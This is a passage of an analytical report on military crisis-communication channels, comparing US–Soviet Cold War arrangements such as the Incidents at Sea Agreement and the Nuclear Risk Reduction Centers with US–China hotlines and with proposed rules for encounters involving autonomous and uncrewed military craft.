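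Russia then largely stayed away from the 2021 seminar. *In Historical First, Russian High-Level Delegates Absent from OSCE Military Doctrine Seminar* (Liechtenstein, 2021) reports that Moscow sent nobody more senior than Konstantin Gavrilov, who led its arms control delegation in Vienna. Russian officials had complained that participants used the seminars for anti-Russian monologues and strayed from doctrine into subjects such as cyber threats, disinformation and artificial intelligence. The second complaint had some basis, because the 2021 agenda included the military response to the pandemic.

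For one session that year, the organizers asked whether deployments and exercises alarm other states more than changes in doctrine do. Gavrilov's speech suggests they mostly do. He mentioned changes in American nuclear doctrine, but he also complained about NATO flights, ships in the Black Sea, exercises, and troops in Poland and the Baltic states. Alexander Graef, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, told Liechtenstein that Russia's low-level attendance was a "carefully prepared political signal". An OSCE official called it a missed opportunity, because the seminar was the only place where generals from all 57 member states could discuss threats together.

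Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year and two weeks after the 2021 seminar closed. In a foreword to *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)* (Simonet 2022), the Austrian ambassador Florian Raunig wrote that a lack of political will had paralyzed some of the OSCE's tested instruments. The 2021 seminar seems to be the most recent. On the usual schedule another was due in 2026, but the Forum decides by consensus, so Russia and Ukraine would both have to agree to hold it.

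## Why the channels lasted, and whether they reduced danger

The liaison missions closed in 1990 and the doctrine seminars may have lapsed, but the Centers still carry launch notices. All six channels are what Fink (2017), in *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, calls "operational" arms control, rather than limits on the forces themselves.

| Channel | Who ran it | Legal form | Frequency of contact | What they exchanged | In a political crisis | State in late 2026 |
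|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison missions, 1946–1990 | Army commanders in Germany | Agreements between commanders, with no end date | Constant patrols, meetings as needed | Access, observation, complaints | Resumed work after the 1962 confinements and the 1985 killing | Closed |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | The two navies | Binding agreement | Complaints as needed, yearly review | Signals, warnings, complaints | Reviews continued after Afghanistan and flight 007 | Apparently in force, no known review since 2021 |
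| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | State Department and Soviet, later Russian, defense ministry | Binding agreement | Around the clock | Launch notices, treaty data | Launch notices continued after 2022, treaty data stopped in 2023 | Working, with much less traffic |
| Chiefs' and ministers' meetings, 1987–1991 | The chiefs and ministers themselves | Agreed schedules, no treaty | One to four meetings a year | Explanations, tours of bases | Later contacts mostly ended after 2014 | High-level dialogue due to resume |
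| Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, 1989 | Chiefs of staff, through attachés and a joint commission | Binding agreement | Yearly on paper, perhaps two commission meetings in all | Radio calls, complaints | No sign that the commission met after 2014 | Apparently in force, little used |
| Doctrine seminars, from 1990 | CSCE, later OSCE | Voluntary, under a political commitment | About every five years | Speeches and questions | Met in 2016 and 2021, with junior Russian attendance in 2021 | None known since 2021 |

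A better measure of a channel's durability than how long it stayed legally in force is whether people on both sides kept using it while their governments were quarreling. By that measure, the liaison missions, the naval reviews (until 2021) and the Centers did best. The 1989 Agreement has been in force for almost 37 years, but hardly anyone is known to have used it.

### Seven explanations

Accounts of why such channels last usually cite some mix of seven features. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of all seven, but they can still rule out a feature as sufficient, if a channel had it and declined anyway, or as necessary, if a channel lasted without it.

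A channel with a narrow purpose gives politicians little reason to interfere. The 1988 launch agreement requires only the planned date, launch area and impact area, and it has outlived the treaties that limited the missiles. But the 1989 Agreement, which covers just four activities, fell into disuse, while the liaison missions lasted 44 years with a very vague task. A narrow agreement can also leave out a serious danger. According to Smith, the United States insisted on excluding encounters between submarines from the 1972 agreement.

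One possible explanation is that channels last when both sides benefit equally. The liaison missions fit this well, since each side could punish the other by restricting its patrols. The New START notices may fit too. Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator of the 1991 START treaty, argued in *The End of Arms Control?* (2020) that New START's openness helped the United States more than Russia, because American society was more open to begin with, and Russia was the side that stopped the notices. But the navies' agreement suggests that the benefits need not be equal or even alike. It lasted even though the prestige of dealing directly with the other navy mattered much more to Soviet officers than to American ones.

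Professional staff may help explain why some channels lasted. Naval officers kept their reviews going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shootdown of flight 007, and they had a personal stake because they would go back to sea. Professional officers also negotiated the 1989 Agreement and were to staff its commission, but they had few encounters to discuss. Civilian professionals can also run a channel, as those in the State Department do with the American center.

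**Routine use.** Operators at the Centers test their link every two hours, so they know it works before they need it. Routine use keeps a channel ready, but it does not make governments want it. In the 2000s the US European Command planned about 100 events a year with Russia, but Washington later canceled them. A closer comparison is Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which all received direct lines to the American center in Washington for the INF Treaty. Sokov and colleagues report that when the treaty ended, Belarus dropped its line, but Kazakhstan and Ukraine kept theirs because they saw other uses for them. All three had used their lines for the same treaty, so their differing relations with Washington probably explain their decisions better than habit does.

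**Low publicity** seems to have helped some channels, though the evidence is mixed. In 1985 local officers settled the ramming of Colonel Lajoie's car within days, but the generals' talks about Major Nicholson became a public dispute after Washington disclosed what had been said. Sokov and colleagues think that today's public accusations make disagreements over compliance harder to resolve. In 2012 American and Russian delegations marked the naval agreement's fortieth anniversary in Washington with speeches and vodka. The fiftieth, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, passed without celebration, which Winkler thought might be no bad thing. However, reporters closely followed the chiefs' tours of 1987–1990 with no obvious harm, and few people noticed the 1989 Agreement's commission, which may have made it easier to neglect.

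**Preset formats** let a duty officer send a launch notice without asking a superior, but they are less important to a channel's survival. The 1989 Agreement has elaborate formats, including radio frequencies and set phrases, while the liaison missions managed with three pages of general rules.

**Backing from the top.** Leaders mattered most at the start. The naval agreement was one of nearly a dozen that the two governments signed at the 1972 Moscow summit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the Centers grew out of the 1985 Geneva summit. After that, the navies needed little more than permission to continue. In 1980 American officials considered postponing the review, but it took place on time. The chiefs' meetings had much stronger support from both leaders, but the contacts that followed still collapsed when relations did. Leaders can close almost any channel, as Putin showed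 with the New START notices, so a channel can last only if they at least tolerate it.

### Channels for hostile times

The circumstances in which governments built a channel explain its later record about as well as its design does. The liaison missions began as the wartime alliance was breaking down. The naval agreement came during a thaw, but the two fleets were still shadowing each other and the United States was fighting in Vietnam. The two governments set up the other four channels after 1985, while Gorbachev was improving relations with the West.

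Air University's review of Winkler's history concludes that the navies cooperated "not just despite broader political tensions but also because of them". When relations worsen, ships follow each other more closely and captains need rules more. The liaison patrols also became more valuable when people feared an attack. But a tour of a rival's bases, or a lecture on its doctrine, mainly appeals to governments that already want to get along. The launch notices are the exception among the later channels, because a missile test is most alarming when the two sides distrust each other.

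This explanation does not fit the years since 2022 well. Hostility should have made the naval reviews more valuable, yet they seem to have stopped. They had survived Russia's seizure of Crimea, and the two navies met in Moscow in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). A large war in Europe, with Washington arming one side, may have made any formal meeting too politically damaging.

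The two militaries still needed contact, however. Wan notes in *Wither Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that soon after the invasion they set up a new line for avoiding accidental clashes, modeled on their arrangement in Syria. The line did not guarantee an answer. The Russian defense ministry ignored Pentagon calls for months, and Sokov and colleagues doubt that a message through the Centers would have done better.

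They also argue that governments are more likely to agree on new measures when neither side is trying to overturn the existing order by force. Rivals can meet that condition, as the United States and the Soviet Union mostly did from the 1960s. Governments can also reach agreement when tension is high. Key negotiations on the European measures of 1986 took place in the worst years of the late Cold War, and the same authors suggest that Able Archer may have helped persuade governments that they needed the measures.

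### Did they make war less likely?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and supporters of confidence-building measures often give the measures some of the credit. Emma Ashford, in the Atlantic Council brief, calls them "instrumental in preventing conflict" and observes that the calmest periods of the Cold War were those with détente and confidence-building. But calm also makes agreements easier to reach. If Sokov and colleagues are right that stability encourages such measures, Ashford's pattern would appear even if the measures had no effect.

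The absence of war would be weak evidence even without this problem. Suppose the chance of a US–Soviet war was 2 percent a year without the channels and 1 percent with them. The chance of avoiding war for 45 years would then be about 40 percent without them and 64 percent with them. Someone who saw only 45 years of peace could not tell whether the channels had halved the risk. Nuclear deterrence could explain the peace instead. Brooks argues that deliberate nuclear war became irrational because each side could survive a first strike and devastate the other.

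Incident counts are closer to what the channels were meant to change. Pedrozo writes that incidents at sea fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the 1972 agreement taking effect. Détente could account for some of that 60 percent drop. The figure of 40 a year is also hard to reconcile with another count. A review of Winkler's book, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, mentions a list of over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including those with the Chinese navy. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviet and Russian navies alone would have exceeded 1,700 by 2016, where the book ends. Either the rate later fell much further or the two counts are based on different definitions of an incident.

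Changes in military activity also distort the numbers. At a workshop reported by the Egmont Institute (2016), a participant pointed out that Russia held very few exercises in the 1990s, halted its long-range flights and cut back its naval patrols. Encounters therefore dropped sharply without anyone behaving better. The participant suspected that the quiet years made matters worse later, because crews and officials lost experience of handling encounters.

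Violations per close encounter would be a better measure than violations per year. Submarines could also serve as a comparison, since the 1972 agreement did not regulate their encounters with each other. If dangerous encounters between surface ships fell while submarine collisions continued at the same rate, that would be evidence that the agreement, rather than the thaw, caused the decline. Secrecy makes this hard to check. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) says it is unclear how effective the current mechanisms for naval incidents will be. The European Leadership Network says the agreements with Russia do not properly account for civilian activities.

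The best available evidence on whether the channels reduced danger is their documented uses, such as Navy Secretary Lehman's examples from the naval reviews and Richard Armitage's message of September 2001. But most accounts of such uses come from participants, who have reason to remember successes.

Some dangerous incidents also ended safely without the use of a channel. According to Sokov and colleagues, Russian officers resolved the 1995 alarm over the Norwegian rocket without needing to contact Washington. In 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not call on the hotlines between the two countries, but no war followed. So an alarm that ended safely after a call might have ended safely without it.

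*Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* examines why the 1972 agreement has remained largely successful, and *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* identifies the reasons for its success and applies them elsewhere. Studying only channels that survived is a sensible way to design a new agreement, but it cannot show which features mattered. The 1989 Agreement also had a limited purpose, military negotiators, reciprocal duties and a required yearly meeting, so a study that left it out would probably overrate all four features.

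The evidence can also be biased the other way, because governments tend to set up channels with the rivals they are most likely to fight. Pairs of countries with hotlines may therefore have more crises than pairs without them. *Summit Meetings* (2021), a statistical study of leaders' meetings and armed conflict, finds that conflicts prompted the meetings but that the meetings did not help manage the conflicts. Summits differ from yearly naval reviews, but the finding is a reason not to assume that contact is useful just because it occurs in dangerous times.

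### Katz's comparison and Stanford's agenda

Daniel Katz avoided part of the selection problem by including a failure, the British–German contacts before the First World War. In his doctoral thesis, *Historical and contemporary strategic engagement in cases of competitive security dynamics* (2018), he asks the same questions about those contacts, US–Soviet contacts during the Cold War and US–Chinese contacts since. Katz concludes that peacetime defense diplomacy between actual or potential adversaries, which he calls "strategic engagement", can reduce the risk of conflict. His book *Defence Diplomacy* (2020) covers the same three cases.

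Da Silva (2021), a Brazilian army officer who reviewed the book, summarizes why Katz thinks the British–German effort failed. Admiral Tirpitz discouraged talks because he feared they would let Britain limit his expansion of the German navy. Officials within each government expressed different positions. Lord Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin in 1912 but failed to ease tensions. When Germany invited King George V to a naval festival at Kiel, apparently as a friendly gesture, the British took it as a show of force. Katz credits the US–Soviet success partly to better relations between civilian and military leaders and partly to a professional culture shared by officers on both sides.

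The comparison supports the case for leaving fleet sizes out of the discussion, as the 1972 agreement did. It is less convincing as proof that defense diplomacy prevents war. Britain and Germany had no nuclear weapons to deter them in 1914, and that difference alone might explain why one rivalry ended in war and the other did not. Katz's US–Soviet chapter also concentrates on the naval agreement and the Standing Consultative Commission, which dealt with compliance under the arms treaties, rather than on the 1989 Agreement, which would have been a harder test.

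At the end of the Cold War, researchers at Stanford University wanted the US and Soviet armed forces to discuss much more. CISAC, a center at the university, described the 1989 Agreement as a step toward "a much deeper and wider network of discussions and agreements". In *Reducing the risks* (1991), Stanford's Scott Sagan set out a new agenda for military talks, covering false warnings, better communication links, doctrine, unauthorized military activity, and the safety and security of weapons.

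These were good subjects for anyone worried about accidental nuclear war. The wider network did appear in the 1990s, when American and Russian officers met frequently. But the joint early-warning center in Moscow, which would have helped most with false warnings, never opened. Officers found it easier to train together as peacekeepers than to share how their nuclear forces worked.

Brooks argues that serving officers should ideally meet regularly to discuss how a crisis might get out of hand, but that if Russia and the United States got along well enough to talk so frankly, they would have less need to. He suggests that retired senior officers do it instead, in private. He also proposes a standing group of cyber experts who would meet every six months, largely so that they would already know each other's thinking when an alarm came. He gives these ideas a relatively low chance, and none of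 the Russian experts he spoke to thought a nontraditional approach was feasible.

### Accidents and deliberate threats

Brooks and many other practitioners doubt that arms control makes a deliberate war less likely, since that depends on politics. They do think it can prevent a war that starts because one side wrongly believes an attack is coming. As former senator Sam Nunn put it, "You can't deter a blunder." Brooks gives the example of an American armored brigade sent to Poland or a Baltic state during a crisis. Washington would mean it as a deterrent, but Russian commanders could hardly distinguish it from preparations to seize Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

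Russia's conduct in 2022 led some specialists to argue that blunders were the wrong thing to worry about. Heather Williams, who directs the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues this in *What we got wrong about nuclear risk reduction*, published in The Hill. She says hotlines and the Centers address misperception and accidents but not intentional escalation. Putin raised the nuclear danger on purpose to intimidate his opponents. A month before the invasion, Russia had joined the other four recognized nuclear powers in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Williams concludes that talk of transparency and shared norms deserves skepticism and that reducing nuclear risk must depend mainly on deterrence, though she also wants the United States to develop new risk-reduction tools.

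The number of Russian nuclear threats supports her view. Perkovich (2026) cites a Voice of America count of 135 between February 2022 and December 2024. No launch notice or naval review could have prevented any of them. Perkovich adds that many attempts to manipulate nuclear risk fail, so a threat may fail without any channel stopping it.

The main reply comes from Wan, who argues that risk reduction matters most when nuclear danger is highest. He agrees that the invasion stopped most of the diplomatic work, but argues that the remaining practical contacts had a purpose because forces on alert and repeated threats also make honest mistakes more dangerous. His example from the Cuban missile crisis shows how deliberate pressure can lead to near-disaster through misunderstanding. American ships used depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The American crews did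 not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and the Soviet crews did not fully understand the signals. One Soviet captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo.

Williams and Wan are therefore mostly describing different dangers, and a government facing deliberate threats needs to address both. Russia's notice before the Oreshnik strike raised the harder question of whether making threats safer also makes them more attractive. Sokov and colleagues suggest that measures more ambitious than launch notices could remove options for nuclear blackmail, which may be one reason Moscow resists such measures. This fits Russia's decision in 2023 to keep giving launch notices but stop reporting on the rest of its long-range forces.

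OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, which summarizes an article in the journal *International Affairs*, raises a more basic objection to the whole idea of managing nuclear risk. It argues that nobody can know enough about secretive nuclear forces to measure the risk, and that trying to do so encourages overconfidence. People have called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals in the name of reducing risk, but also for new weapons and renewed testing. Without a way to measure the risk, analysis cannot settle who is right. Wan concedes part of this point. Putin described stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Western governments saw it as an escalation.

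The objection weakens the case for the channels less than it first appears. The OUPblog article accepts that particular measures, such as crisis communications, can be worthwhile and may reduce danger. It recommends that supporters argue for these measures directly instead of through a general theory of risk. A launch notice is easy to defend this way, because people can see why a warning crew would want one without knowing the yearly probability of nuclear war.

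## American attempts to build the same channels with China

All the evidence so far comes from one pair of rivals, so it cannot show whether the same designs would work for others. Since 1998, American officials have tried to set up several of these channels with China. The two governments have agreed on naval talks, telephone lines, conduct at sea and in the air, and the sharing of military plans. The two sides still hold the naval talks regularly, but Chinese officials have often ignored or refused American calls during crises.

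### What the Americans borrowed and what changed

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 resembles the yearly review under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Its text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, provides for an annual meeting of two or three days led by an admiral or general, working groups of experts, and special meetings if both sides want them. The delegations keep the details confidential. But the agreement contains no rules for ships or aircraft, only suggested topics, such as how ships should communicate when they meet.

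The two governments had thus copied the meeting without the rules it was supposed to review. Redden and Saunders also found that American officers wanted to use the meeting to work out procedures for close encounters, while their Chinese counterparts wanted to discuss wider political and military issues.

The meeting is also easier to skip than the U.S.–Soviet review it was modeled on, because a side that cannot take part only has to give written notice. In 1980, the fear of seeming to breach the 1972 agreement helped keep the U.S. Navy from postponing its review. A Chinese official who wanted to stay away would have less reason to worry about appearing to break an agreement.

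In April 1998 the US and Chinese foreign ministers announced a telephone line between their presidents, modeled on the Washington–Moscow hotline but carrying voice instead of only text. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), the talks that produced it began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, much as the Cuban crisis had led to the first hotline.

The defense telephone link applied the hotline idea to the two defense ministries. According to Space War's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline*, the United States proposed the link in 2003, and it was to be China's first direct military telephone link with any country. The two sides agreed to it in February 2008. That April, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call and briefly congratulated General Liang Guanglie on becoming defense minister (*Gates Tests Phone Connection with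 China*, 2008).

In 2015 the two ministries added video and wrote down how to arrange a call. Under the text published by the USC US-China Institute, a call works as follows:

1. One side sends a written request that names the caller, the person wanted, the reason and a proposed time. It normally gives 48 hours' notice but may skip this in a crisis.
2. The other side replies in writing within 24 hours, and may say no.
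3. If the person wanted is unavailable in a crisis, either side may propose someone else.

The procedure is voluntary, and the defense link cannot be used until both sides have agreed to talk. That requirement sets it apart from the older channels more than the switch from text to voice does. An American president could send a message over the 1963 hotline whether or not Soviet leaders wished to reply, and a duty officer at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers can send a launch notice at any hour.

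In November 2014 the two defense ministries signed two further understandings. One sets rules for encounters between warships and military aircraft and is the closest counterpart to the 1972 rules. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had discussed such rules in June 2013, and a dangerous encounter involving an American P-8 patrol plane made the talks more urgent, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*. Under a later amendment, pilots should keep a secure distance, communicate clearly and "refrain from the use of uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", the Macau Daily Times reported.

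These rules are voluntary, whereas the 1972 agreement is binding. The China specialist Bonnie Glaser told Marine Link that an aggressive operator could ignore them and that they set no consequences for violations. The lack of penalties is less damaging than it sounds, because the US–Soviet agreement had none either and relied on complaints and the yearly review. The Chinese and American navies now review the 2014 rules at their own annual meeting, which previously had nothing specific to examine.

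The other understanding, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014), draws on the European measures and the doctrine seminars. Each side may brief the other on new strategy papers and invite observers to exercises, with at least eight weeks' notice. Despite its title, the memorandum's two original annexes do not require either side to announce an exercise or a missile test, whereas the European and US–Soviet measures required advance notice of at least some exercises.

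### How the channels worked under strain

Freeman and McFarland compare what happened in six tense episodes.

| Date | Event | What happened to the contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| April 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
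| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them; nobody seems to have used the defense link |
| Autumn 2020 | Chinese officials feared an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reached his counterpart over the defense link and reassured him |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could not reach their counterparts |
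| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon | China refused Austin's call |

The 2001 collision killed the Chinese pilot and damaged the American plane. Redden and Saunders write that the two countries suspended military contacts for more than a year, though the maritime talks resumed slightly sooner. The delegations met in April 2002, for only their third annual meeting in the four years since the signing. The Office of International Information Programs (2002) described the atmosphere as "professional and cooperative". By contrast, the US and Soviet navies had kept up their reviews after the invasion of Afghanistan and the destruction of flight 007.

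China went further in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, by canceling the maritime talks, the yearly defense policy talks and planned discussions between theater commanders, who run operations in a region. Dangerous encounters continued. In June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the bow of the destroyer USS *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait. The Center for Maritime Strategy found this ironic, since Xi had once championed the 2014 rules.

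American officials had understood the defense link to be meant for incidents like the balloon crisis of February 2023. When Austin tried to call after the balloon came down, the Chinese defense ministry replied that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The channel had failed seriously, but the refusal apparently did not breach the 2015 procedure, which allows the receiving side to decline.

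Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore the military talks, and the maritime group met again in April 2024. That September Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke with General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theater Command. In November China declined a meeting of defense ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime talks went ahead, according to the Vietnamese research site Nghiên cứu Biển Đông. Chinese leaders showed their displeasure by declining the senior meeting but kept the working-level channel open, much as the Americans had cut the social program in 1980 but kept the review.

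The two militaries have continued the talks, meeting in Hawaii in November 2025 and again in May 2026 (CGTN, 2026). They held their latest annual session in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026. They reviewed compliance with the 2014 rules and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The official account does not include the number of unsafe encounters, so it provides no evidence that the talks reduced them.

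Crisis communication has advanced less. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 that he and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, would set up more military channels. Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a "longstanding ritual" unlikely to have much practical effect. A working group on crisis communication has existed since 2020 and has discussed many of the crisis guidelines that unofficial delegations had already accepted. Michael Swaine, who has helped run crisis simulations with Chinese participants for more than 15 years, wrote in the Quincy Institute manual *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* that the two governments still had no final agreement on the guidelines by August 2026. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 joins existing lines that have a poor record in emergencies.

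### Chinese objections

Many Chinese strategists doubt that safer encounters would benefit China. American ships and aircraft regularly collect intelligence in China's exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States and most other countries treat such zones as international waters for military purposes, while China considers the surveillance hostile and illegal. Agreeing to rules that make these patrols safer might also look like accepting them. Freeman and McFarland summarize the objection as "seatbelts for speeders," because a driver who feels protected may drive faster.

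The risk is also useful to China. Redden and Saunders describe Chinese harassment as what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", an attempt to make the patrols dangerous enough that the Americans stop them. One Chinese officer told the Americans that his side cared about its people's safety but put national security first. Appeals to the shared interests of sailors worked well with the Soviet Navy, but they do not address this deliberate use of risk.

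In 2021 a Chinese defense ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, made a similar complaint in public, saying that Washington should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific" (Carnegie Endowment 2021). The argument is coherent, but there is little evidence for it. American patrols, which withholding the channel was supposed to discourage, continued while China boycotted the talks in 2022 and 2023.

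The Soviet Navy had a stronger reason than China's to accept rules. By 1972 its ships and aircraft were watching American forces around the world and could be harassed in return. Redden and Saunders found no such balance with China in 2012, when Chinese surveillance was mostly regional. They also thought the Chinese navy might gain little at home from an agreement, since confronting American ships won it public support and money. They expected some of these conditions to change over the next 10 to 15 years as the navy grew and operated farther from China. The regular reviews of the 2014 rules fit that forecast, but they could equally result from the political thaw. China has already canceled the talks once when relations soured.

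A second objection is that openness favors the stronger side. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, while the United States and China are not, so China cannot negotiate as freely. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Chinese leaders prioritize building forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, and keeping those forces secret. Secrecy made sense for a country with a small arsenal, because a rival that knew where the missiles were could destroy them. Ashford points out that China has less to fear from openness as its forces grow. Her argument applies better to notices of exercises than to information about where missiles are hidden.

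Chinese negotiators also want to discuss what causes crises before agreeing on how to manage them. They see American policies, above all on Taiwan, as the causes. American negotiators fear that such a discussion would never end. Swaine proposes two linked sets of talks, one on policy and one on procedures, which would at least keep a dispute about Taiwan from taking up all the time meant for discussing telephone lines.

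### Why nobody answers

Freeman and McFarland argue that the Chinese system makes a quick answer very difficult even when an official might want to give one. Instructions pass down more easily than information passes up, and a junior official who talks directly to a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. So nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have chosen a response, "which may take days if not longer". The person who answers may also have little authority. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* (2024) notes that Dong Jun did not belong to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces.

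According to Swaine's manual, Chinese leaders first try to settle who is to blame, whether the event could have been an accident, and how close it was to Chinese territory or to an important political date. An early American request for a call between presidents can make things worse, because Xi may feel obliged to take a hard public position before his advisers have established the facts.

*China Brief* instead interprets the silence as a deliberate choice that reveals how dangerous Chinese leaders think a crisis is. They answered in 2020, when they feared an American attack, and refused in 2023, when they did not. Wang Xue of Nanjing University likewise writes that China delays communication to show resolve and exert pressure.

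Both explanations probably hold, at different stages. The delays of hours in 2001 and days in 1999 suggest that the Chinese government was still deciding how to respond, although they could also have been a show of anger. Slow deliberation cannot explain why the wider military talks stayed suspended for over a year after August 2022. American officials would still be unwise to treat an unanswered call as proof that Chinese leaders are calm, since in the first hours those leaders may just not have decided what to say.

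Even a message that gets through may not reassure its recipient. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) recounts a simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. According to Swaine's manual, Chinese leaders tend to trust the movements of American forces more than diplomatic messages. A note like the one Richard Armitage sent Moscow in 2001, explaining that a higher alert was not directed at Russia, might therefore be less convincing in Beijing.

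Freeman and McFarland recommend, among other things, a text line like the one the risk researcher Christian Ruhl proposed. It would let a junior official confirm that a message had arrived without replying to its contents. This would restore a useful feature of the 1963 hotline and suit a system in which nobody may improvise on the telephone, but it would not make leaders decide any faster.

### What China exchanges with its neighbors

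China's agreements with Russia show that its armed forces can exchange military information routinely. In 1996 China signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that limits exercises near their borders and requires yearly data on forces there. A second agreement, in 1997, reduced the forces within 100 kilometers of the border and provided for four inspections a year. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that Russia sends its notices under both agreements through the same center that exchanges messages with Washington. They could not tell whether China has a similar office.

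China and Russia also agreed in 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile and space launches, and in 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. Russia had a far larger nuclear arsenal than China, so Chinese leaders evidently do not reject every exchange with a stronger power. Such notices also avoid the obstacle that Freeman and McFarland describe, because leaders approve the arrangement in advance.

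According to *China Brief*, at least six lines connect Chinese and Indian units along their disputed border, where the two armies have clashed several times. Battalion and brigade commanders can use them immediately, without the 48-hour procedure. But a line to local commanders does not guarantee an answer, since China has ignored calls on its line with the Philippines during disputes at sea.

The land agreements fit Chinese interests better than the American proposals do. Both sides keep troops at the same border and accept the same limits, and the rules do not make it easier for a distant power to patrol China's coast. Good relations with Moscow also helped. Launch notices look like the easiest of the Cold War designs to extend to the United States, since they reveal little about hidden forces and do not imply approval of American patrols. In September 2024, China told the United States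 in advance that it would test an intercontinental missile over the Pacific, although no agreement required it to.

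## Rules for encounters with uncrewed and autonomous forces

In 2016 a Chinese ship took an American underwater drone from the sea, and it was doubtful whether any agreement protected the drone. Armed forces are now buying many more uncrewed craft. Remote operators steer some of them, while others are autonomous, meaning they select some of their own actions. The Cold War agreements were written with captains and pilots in mind. Since 2020 a small group of American researchers has been working out how to extend those agreements to uncrewed craft.

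### The autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that governments cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until armies have fought with it. They added that talks modeled on Cold War confidence-building could help governments learn faster, but that the old measures would probably fail unless governments adapted them.

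Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed the idea into a proposal for an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for aircraft and ships, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They reasoned that a human crew can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous craft follows its program even when it no longer suits the situation. Its owners cannot recall it after a ceasefire if its radio link fails, and if it opens fire, the other side cannot tell whether anyone meant it to.

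The contrast with human crews was fair in 2021 but is less sharp now, because current AI models can interpret broad instructions. A captain from the other side who meets an autonomous craft still cannot know how its software will interpret those instructions.

Besides the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, Horowitz and Scharre looked to prize law, the rules that European states developed for warships and licensed raiders in wartime. The captains of these ships were out of contact with their governments for long periods, much like an autonomous craft without a communications link. Prize law set out which ships they could attack, what markings to carry and how to treat captured crews. It broke down in the First World War because a submarine that surfaced to comply with it risked being sunk. Any rule that makes a new weapon useless or very vulnerable is likely to break down too.

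Few people worked on the proposal at first. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant at a workshop that followed guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building for uncrewed systems that day than in all previous years.

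Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine officer, drafted specific provisions for the United States and China in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). He suggested that the United States and its allies first declare that they will apply existing safety rules to uncrewed craft. The United States and China would then make small changes to their 2014 rules for encounters and later negotiate a fuller agreement. The table combines the main rules from the 2021 and 2024 proposals. Its last column draws largely on Shugart's lists of what observers can and cannot verify.

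| Proposed rule | What it would require | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast showing how autonomous a craft is | The marking, but not whether it is true |
| Movement | Uncrewed craft follow collision rules and keep a safe distance | Position, speed and altitude |
| Off-limits areas | No autonomous craft, or no armed uncrewed ones, in certain places | Craft it can detect, but not the total number |
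| Sensors and control links | No blinding of cameras or jamming of radio links | Often only that something has failed |
| Seized craft | No boarding or salvage without the owner's consent | Whether the craft comes back |
| Loss of control | A notice that a craft no longer responds to its operators | The notice, but not the fault |
| Nuclear weapons | None on uncrewed craft | Very little |
| Consultation | Notice of deployments, a hotline, military talks about incidents | Whether the other side takes part |

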